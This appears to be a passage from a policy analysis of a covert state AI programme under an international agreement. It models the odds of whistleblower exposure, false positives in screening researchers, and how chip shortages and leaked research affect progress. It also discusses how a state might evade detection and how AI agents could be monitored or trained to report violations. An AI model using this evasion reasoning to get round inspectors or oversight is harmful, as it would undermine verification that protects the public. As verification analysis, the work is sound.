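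The 0.1% is only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the rate from three American scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest rate that would fit. The surveillance and the FBI case each lasted six years. The surveillance agency had 30,000 people, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year, while the FBI case involved about 500 people, which gives 245 in a million. The table shows the chance of exposure within three years at these rates.

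| Members | p = 0.1% | FBI case (0.0245%) | Surveillance case (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 26% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 59% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 78% | 31% | 0.6% |

(Grimes' own formula allows for at most one expected leak a year, and would give 69% instead of 78%.)

The two lower rates are probably too low. Grimes counted everyone who worked for the surveillance agency, and this makes each person look better at keeping secrets, because most of them knew nothing about the programme. Nobody involved had been offered asylum or could go to an inspector. But all three secrets came out, and the sample leaves out better-kept secrets that never came out. The three also came out in a country with a free press and courts that sometimes protect informants. A rate of 0.1% therefore seems possible for a state whose staff can travel and meet inspectors, but optimistic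 for one whose staff can't.

The weaker assumption is that each person's chance of talking is independent of everyone else's, because members of a programme share the same leaders, security rules and beliefs about whether the work is justified. Suppose that half of all such programmes keep their staff so loyal that nobody ever talks, and that in the other half each person has a 0.2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a 500-person programme is exposed within three years falls from 78% to 48%. For a 100-person programme, it falls only from 26% to 23%. If loyalty is shared in this way, a large staff gives outsiders less advantage than the simple formula suggests.

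Exposure can also spread from one person to another. A successful escape may encourage others to follow, though an arrest may frighten everyone else into silence. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes the process as memoryless, meaning that past events don't change the risk. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to hold for a frightened workforce.

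Many members may know too little to report anything. If only 50 of the 500 understand that the work breaks an agreement, the chance that someone reports it within three years drops to 14%. Baker and colleagues take this limit most seriously, since they accept that a state might divide up knowledge well enough, and choose loyal enough people, for every accomplice to lie. But dividing up knowledge hampers AI research, because the people who choose the data, write the kernels and diagnose a failing run constantly have to share what they learn.

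Staff turnover makes exposure more likely, because people who leave can still reveal the programme. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the original formula, which had let the total chance of exposure fall as members died, when it can only rise. If a programme of 500 replaces 10% of its staff each year, 600 people know about it by the third year, and this turnover raises the chance of exposure within three years slightly, from 78% to 81%.

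By the same arithmetic, years without a report are fairly good evidence against a large programme in an open country, but almost no evidence against a small one. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a state has a covert programme of 300 people at 10%. After three years without a report, that estimate should fall to about 4% if p is 0.1%, but only to 8% at the FBI rate. If the suspected programme has just 40 people, the estimate should fall only to 9%, even with the higher p.

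### False alarms

Screening researchers for suspicious changes has a different weakness, which is that most of the people flagged may be innocent. Suppose officials screen 30,000 researchers, a plausible figure for the world's supply, and 300 of them work for a covert programme. The officials look for unexplained job changes, gaps in publication and unusual travel. If their screen flags 90% of the people involved and 5% of everyone else, it will flag 270 members of the programme and 1,485 innocent people, so only about 15% of those flagged will be involved.

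Even the 5% false-positive rate may be optimistic, since researchers stop publishing for many ordinary reasons, such as joining a company, falling ill or having children. At that rate, the screen would flag 1,500 people even if the programme didn't exist. The officials could treat 1,755 flags as evidence of a programme only if they knew the false-positive rate very precisely, because a rate of 5.85% would produce the same number without one.

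The result depends heavily on whom they screen, and on whether they have a second test.

| What the officials screen | People flagged | Of whom involved |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 researchers, 300 involved | 1,755 | 15% |
| 30,000 researchers, 40 involved | 1,534 | 2% |
| 6,000 researchers in one suspected state, 300 involved | 555 | 49% |
| 30,000 researchers, 300 involved, two separate tests | 317 | 77% |

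Other intelligence that points to one state is very valuable because it rules out most of the innocent people before screening starts. A second test helps even more, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. Someone who has left work to care for a parent will look odd in both publication and employment records, but a short conversation with a former colleague might explain why they left.

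Officials also don't have to find every member of a programme, because one confirmed member is enough to expose it. They can therefore ignore weak signals and concentrate on groups of researchers from the same laboratory who are flagged close together. A laboratory with 200 researchers should produce about ten false flags spread over a year, so ten in a single month would be very unlikely by chance. An analyst would still have to rule out other explanations, such as recruitment by a rival employer or a round of redundancies. An agreement that closed laboratories would cause many redundancies in its first year.

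Acting on the flags is also slow. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under these rules, intelligence services can use screening to decide where to look next, but screening alone would rarely justify an inspection.

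### Civil liberties, loyalty and lie detectors

Nearly all the people watched would be innocent, and screening them with a single test would put many of them under suspicion. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. A government might also learn which of its scientists had spoken to foreigners, and punish them.

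Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by covering only very large uses of computing and by agreeing in advance on a narrow set of questions. Employees could then tell their own government if an inspector asked for trade secrets. Scher adds that some methods are much less intrusive than others. A whistleblower channel, unlike software that records everything researchers do at work, collects nothing about people who don't use it. These are good arguments for starting with whistleblower channels and interviews, but weaker ones for a permanent register of where every AI researcher works. Such a register would be dangerous in the hands of a repressive government even if nobody ever set up a covert programme.

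Another objection is that key staff won't talk, because a government can choose people who believe in the work, pay them well and threaten the rest. Scher and colleagues answer that some members may themselves fear superintelligence, which gives them a motive to talk that weapons engineers rarely have. The National Academies argue more generally that a state can screen out likely informants but can't be sure that those who pass will stay loyal.

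Both replies are plausible, but they are weaker where people can't leave. Asylum for a whistleblower's family is little use if the family needs official approval to travel, as the relatives of some Chinese AI executives now do. Fewer Chinese specialists may also live abroad in future. The Spectator Australia argues that by blocking the sale of Manus, China ended the practice of moving technology companies to Singapore to make them look less Chinese. Employees of such companies are among the easiest for foreign officials to meet. If travel becomes rare for all of a country's leading researchers, absence from a conference is also no longer a clue.

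Reliable lie detection would solve part of the problem, but nobody has it. American intelligence agencies give all their staff polygraph tests, which record signs of stress such as a faster pulse, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher would sponsor research into better methods, and thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide whom to question further. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. The disagreement affects how much assurance an agreement can provide, since in *AI 2040* better lie detectors are one reason the parties eventually become confident that no covert programme exists.

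A much better detector would still make many mistakes when used on everyone. If it caught 99% of liars and wrongly accused 1% of honest people, it would flag 297 members of the programme and 297 innocent researchers. It would be far more useful for questioning a few dozen people whom other evidence already pointed to. But a government running a covert programme could also use the detector on its own staff, to find anyone thinking of reporting the programme. Whether the detector helped inspectors overall would depend on which side used it more freely, and a repressive state would have the advantage.

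### Fewer people to watch

AI agents weaken all these methods by reducing the number of people who have to know about the programme. If agents let a state do the work of 300 researchers and engineers with 150, the chance that one of them exposes the programme within three years falls from 59% to 36%, assuming again that p is 0.1%. With 75 people it falls to 20%. Screening also becomes less accurate. If only 75 of 30,000 researchers belonged to the programme, members would make up only 4% of the people flagged.

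The effect is smaller when the rest of the staff are included. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead the organisation, build and maintain its data centres and supervise the AI. If 200 of these people know enough to report the programme, cutting the researchers from 300 to 75 lowers the three-year chance of exposure from 78% to 56%. An electrician may not know what a building full of chips is for, but could still tell an inspector that it exists. As AI agents take over more of the research, intelligence services would have more reason to look for non-research staff and less reason to follow famous scientists.

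AI agents that do engineering work could also become informants. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train them to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the violation. The requirement would work only if it applied before the state obtained its models.

According to Scher, one advantage of the change is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Software could read the agents' code and conversations and pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector. But this would work only on chips the inspectors know about. If a covert programme's researchers are mostly agents running on hidden chips, inspectors would still have to search for the chips.

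*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. Intelligence services would then need human sources more, but a covert programme would employ fewer people they could recruit, and meeting those people would be more dangerous.

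The timing of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, its author writes that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has already taken over much of AI research. If the agreement is signed before then, a covert programme would still need hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might talk. If governments wait until a few dozen people and a stolen model can do the same work, inspectors could interview every well-known researcher in the country and still miss the programme.

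## Putting the inputs together for a notional programme

A shortage of chips, people or data can slow a programme even if it escapes the inspectors. The fullest public attempt to combine these effects comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 with a supplement on covert projects. The group recommends the deal in its scenario and intends its account of the deal's effects as a prediction.

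### What the AI Futures Project expects

The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the American government does its part competently. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The AI Futures Project told a reader that China has about 500,000 in the branch where it runs a covert programme.

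A share of the world's chips is easily confused with a share of China's. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure first to all existing chips and later to China's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, puts China's compute before the deal at 16 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the world's total. A hidden 1.5% would be 240,000 H100-equivalents if it is a share of China's stock, but 3 million if it is a share of the world's.

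Progress is slow in either case. Astral Codex Ten reports that a programme with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox also say in their summary of the plan that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects.

The puzzled reader had worked out from the branch that the covert programme would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader couldn't see why one year's work should take more than ten, since the deal pauses development in 2030, roughly a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and all research is public afterwards. The project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert programme has.

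### Why less compute means slower progress in the model

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* gives the calculation behind that reply. It estimates that a developer with a tenth of the compute for research and development would go through an intelligence explosion about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The tenfold cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

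In the model, a developer's capability depends on its effective training compute, E, which weights each FLOP by the efficiency of the methods used at the time. E grows by T × S each year, where T is the computation used for training that year and S is the efficiency of the methods. The growth rate of E is therefore T × S ÷ E.

If T falls to a tenth, this rate also falls to a tenth at first. But the developer keeps its existing model and its methods go on improving, so the rate recovers until E grows as fast as S. From then on, the speed depends on how quickly the developer can improve its methods. This is slower than before, partly because the developer can run fewer experiments. It also needs better methods than a rival with more chips to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. The total slowdown, N, is

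N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β

where k is the slowdown due to the loss of research effort, and β (beta) says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, N equals k, and if β is very large, N approaches 10. With k at 3.2 and β at 1.25, for example, N is 6.

The model gives staff size very little weight. Human and AI labour contribute to research effort, but experiment compute accounts for nearly all of it during an intelligence explosion. The project estimated the effect of experiment compute by polling AI researchers, which is weak evidence on a question that company records have not settled. If people can replace chips more easily than the model assumes, a state with hundreds of good researchers would do better than the project expects. But *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) attributes most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure to the unknown speed at which methods are improving today.

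Treating all training as one continuous run biases the model in the covert programme's favour. A real programme that changed its design might have to restart training from random parameters, which takes much longer with few chips.

Suppose that a leading company has 20 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research and development (an invented share). A covert programme with 500,000 has a fortieth of the company's total. If every tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the model implies that a fortyfold cut makes it 18 times slower, with a range of 7 to 28. Davidson uses a factor of about five for each tenfold change, which would make progress 13 times slower. The model should therefore produce roughly "more than a decade" for a year's work, although nobody has tested whether the same factor holds over such a large cut.

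### Objections to the estimate

One critic in the discussion thinks the project worries too much about covert programmes. As the critic understands it, most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a state that couldn't replace them would run out before it finished. The five-year figure is only the critic's impression, but the objection is serious for any programme that needs a decade.

The same critic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because regulators would be too small, too slow and too busy with other complaints. The AI Futures Project hopes that publication will help, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries their rivals can use at once. But another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. If the critic is right about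 regulators, a covert programme would have much more new research to copy than the scenario assumes.

Others worry about a new type of AI that needs little compute. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked how the model handles a rush to build a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that the deal gives no particular reason to expect more of them. This is a reasonable forecast, but a low base rate doesn't rule out such a discovery, and a single one would make the estimate useless.

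A more basic objection is that superintelligence may not be near, or may be less powerful than the scenario supposes. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible for this reason. Even if Lee is right, an analyst must still judge whether a covert programme could build a better hacking model, which requires a much smaller advance than an intelligence explosion.

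The effect of a chip shortage depends heavily on how far the programme still has to advance. A commenter on the compute model used a similar framework to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed by destroying 90% of the leading laboratory's compute and attacking the supply chain. The estimate was about 7.5 years for an early strike but only six months for one shortly before the final model finished training. A covert programme that starts close to its goal would likewise lose little time through having few chips.

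### A simpler calculation

The effect of each assumption is easier to see in a much simpler model. Suppose a covert programme will reach its goal when its methods are ten times as efficient as at the start of the agreement. Suppose also that developers working openly triple the efficiency of their methods each year, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort, so a team with a quarter of the effort goes half as fast. With the same research effort as the open developers, the programme would take log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years to make the tenfold gain. With a fraction F of that effort, it would take 2.1 ÷ √F years.

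| Research effort, compared with open developers | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 |
| 35% | 3.5 |
| 4.6% | 9.8 |
| 1% | 21 |

The last three rows use the earlier results for a programme with 1% of its rival's research compute. If people can easily replace chips, the programme's research effort is 35% of the rival's with equal research staff and 4.6% with a tenth of the staff. If people can't replace chips at all, it is 1%.

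The calculation assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. If each tenfold gain made further progress about three times slower, full effort would take 3.9 years and 4.6% effort would take 18 years.

The 4.6% case agrees fairly well with an informal guess from the AI Futures Project. It imagines a world that has dismantled its chip factories, where a covert programme with about 100,000 chips improves its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 over a decade. A hundredfold gain in ten years would require about 18% effort in the simple model, which seems high for a programme working alone.

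Chip failures greatly delay a slow programme. If half of the chips fail every five years and research effort falls in proportion, the 4.6% case takes 16 years instead of 9.8 to reach a tenfold gain, and the 1% case never reaches it.

### How much open research leaks in

These times assume that the programme discovers everything itself. If it can also use a share s of the progress that others make openly, the time falls to 2.1 ÷ (√F + s) years. If it can use half of that progress (s = 0.5), the 4.6% case takes 2.9 years instead of 9.8, and the 1% case takes 3.5 instead of 21.

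This addition is somewhat generous, because a hidden team will sometimes discover what others are about to publish. If all of its own work duplicated the leaked ideas, the tenfold gain would take 4.2 years, still less than half the time the 4.6% programme would need alone.

The share that leaks depends on the kind of progress as well as on publication rules. The scenario predicts that new network designs and better optimisers will spread easily, while large collections of reinforcement learning environments, software tailored to particular chips, and methods that pay off only at scale will spread much less. The agreement is therefore designed to make models stronger mainly by adding chips, which a covert programme can't copy.

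Davidson would do the opposite at first, limiting chips and letting methods improve. He accepts that more methods would leak to covert programmes, and suggests tightening security and favouring methods that need a lot of compute. Developers could also design their software and hardware together, so that the software ran very inefficiently on a covert programme's chips. This might not work, because AI agents are already good at adapting software to a new chip.

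Publication could even give a covert programme methods that legal developers are banned from using. In the scenario, companies must publish new methods before governments decide which are too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that a state breaking the deal could apply all the banned methods at once. A covert programme could do the same with any that work on its smaller stock of chips, so it might gain more from published research than the companies that funded it.

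Leaks are also unlikely to come at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that frontier companies often find improvements equivalent to 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twofold ones and, rarely, tenfold ones. If their effects multiplied, about 13 of the small improvements would equal a single tenfold one, which a spy could steal in an afternoon. An average leak rate may therefore be badly wrong for any particular programme.

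Progress can also leak through models. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants stronger action against China, but if its finding is even partly right, Chinese laboratories' past speed owed a lot to leakage that an agreement might stop.

Under a research ban, there would be less progress to leak. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. By the square-root rule, open progress would then fall to between 10% and 32% of its earlier speed. If half of that progress leaked in, the 4.6% programme would need between 5.6 and 7.9 years, roughly two to three times the 2.9 years it would need if open research continued at full speed.

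### Getting started

Before research can proceed at these rates, the programme has to assemble a team, move its software to the hidden chips and learn to run a large cluster. The table gives illustrative times for a programme with tens of thousands of domestic chips. The staffing times are assumptions, and the others follow from the earlier estimates for porting and large training runs.

| One-off delay | State with frontier laboratories | State without them |
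|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and vetting the team | 6 months | 12 months |
| Moving the software to domestic chips | 9 months | 18 months |
| Learning to run a very large cluster | 3 months | 24 months |
| Total, one after another | 18 months | 54 months |
| Total, with overlap | 12 months | 30 months |

Much of this work can overlap. The first engineers can start on the software when only half the team has arrived, and they need few chips at first. They learn to run large clusters later in the port, as they test the software on more and more chips. Meanwhile, other staff can collect text and build practice tasks, though they need a working model to check how difficult the tasks are.

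The programme cannot rehearse a large run until its software trains a model correctly, and it should not start the full run until the rehearsals have gone well. If the same few experienced engineers have to recruit staff, move the software and plan the first run, these jobs will overlap less than the table suggests.

A programme using Nvidia chips would avoid most of the porting work in the second row. The state with frontier laboratories might then start within about six months. The other state would still need most of its 30 months, because learning to run a large cluster takes it longer than porting the software.

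### Two states with the same chips

Suppose each state has hidden chips equal to 1% of the open developers' research compute. The state with frontier laboratories puts 300 people on the programme, a tenth of the open developers' research staff. If people can replace chips fairly easily, its research effort is 4.6% of the open developers'. The other state finds 30 suitable people, so it has 1% of both the chips and the staff, and its effort is 1% however easily people can replace chips.

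The two states would also differ in how well they use leaked ideas. A published method often leaves out details that an experienced team can fill in from its own work. The calculation assumes that the state with frontier laboratories can use half of open progress and the other state a quarter.

| | State with frontier laboratories | State without them |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 4.6% | 1% |
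| Share of open progress it can use | 50% | 25% |
| Time to get started | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Total time to a tenfold gain, without leakage | 11 years | 23 years |
| Total time to a tenfold gain, with leakage | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |

The last row accounts for other people's research, which continues while the programme is getting started. After a year of preparation, the state with frontier laboratories can draw on a year of outside work, so adding the full delay to the 2.9 years calculated earlier would give a figure that is too long, 3.9 years.

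A state without frontier laboratories takes about twice as long, with or without leakage. Its disadvantage is larger if it also starts from weaker models. Suppose its best available model is eight months behind because its methods are worse. At 1% effort and with no leakage, it would need 6.7 years to make up those eight months. This is a good reason to find out what a state already had when it signed the agreement.

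With a published recipe, the two states' times would be much closer, because they would depend mainly on the one-off delays and the length of the training run.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 4.6% case, leaving out the time needed to get started.

| Assumption | Years without leakage | Years if half of open progress leaks in |
|---|---|---|
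| As in the basic calculation | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Effort is 1% | 21 | 3.5 |
| Effort is 35% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Progress is proportional to effort, not to its square root | 46 | 3.8 |
| Open developers' methods improve sixfold a year | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| The programme needs a hundredfold gain | 20 | 5.9 |

For a programme that must make its own discoveries, the relation between effort and progress matters most. If twice the effort produces twice the progress, the time rises from 9.8 years to 46, and the programme is little cause for concern. The evidence doesn't establish what the relation is, so precise forecasts for an isolated programme deserve little trust.

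Leakage makes most of these disputes much less important. If half of open progress leaks in at the basic rate, a programme gets its tenfold gain in 4.2 years even if its own researchers achieve nothing. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out what the programme can copy before estimating how productive its researchers are.

Both columns depend on how much improvement is still needed. Two analysts who agree on everything else will have estimates that differ by a factor of two if one thinks a dangerous model requires a tenfold improvement and the other thinks it requires a hundredfold one.

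### Counting a shortage only once

Multiplying a separate penalty for each weakness can overstate the total slowdown, because the weaknesses may share a cause. For example, an analyst might halve a programme's speed for poor software, again for weak data and again for failed training runs, and conclude that it works at an eighth of the normal rate. But if all three problems come from a lack of ten experienced engineers, the state could fix most of them by finding those engineers. The 4.6% figure already allows for a small staff, so a further staffing penalty would count the same shortage twice.

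Halving the useful speed of the hidden chips halves the research compute but slows progress by less than half. In the 4.6% case, the time without leakage rises only from 9.8 years to 10.3, because people do much of the work. If people can't replace chips, it rises from 21 years to 30. An analyst who has converted Ascend chips into H100-equivalents using their measured training speed has already accounted for poor software and should not subtract for it again.

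AI agents can lead to the opposite error. Counting them as extra staff while also counting the chips they run on as research compute makes the programme look stronger than it is.

The Chinese laboratories' lag of two to eight months is a useful check on the final estimate, but adding it to separate delays for chips and porting would count those delays twice.

| Question | Evidence to seek | Common error |
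|---|---|---|
| How many chips are hidden? | Sales and factory records, electricity use | Confusing a share of the world's chips with a share of one state's |
| How far is the programme from its goal? | Tests of the best models the state had at signing | Assuming that it starts from nothing |
| What can it copy? | Published methods and whether they work on small clusters, thefts, distillation | Treating everything published as equally useful |
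| Who leads the work? | Whereabouts of people who have directed large runs | Counting engineers without asking what they have done |
| Has it finished getting started? | Software for the domestic chip, signs of a long training run | Treating early slowness as permanent |
| Do two weaknesses have the same cause? | Which people or chips would fix both | Multiplying the penalties |
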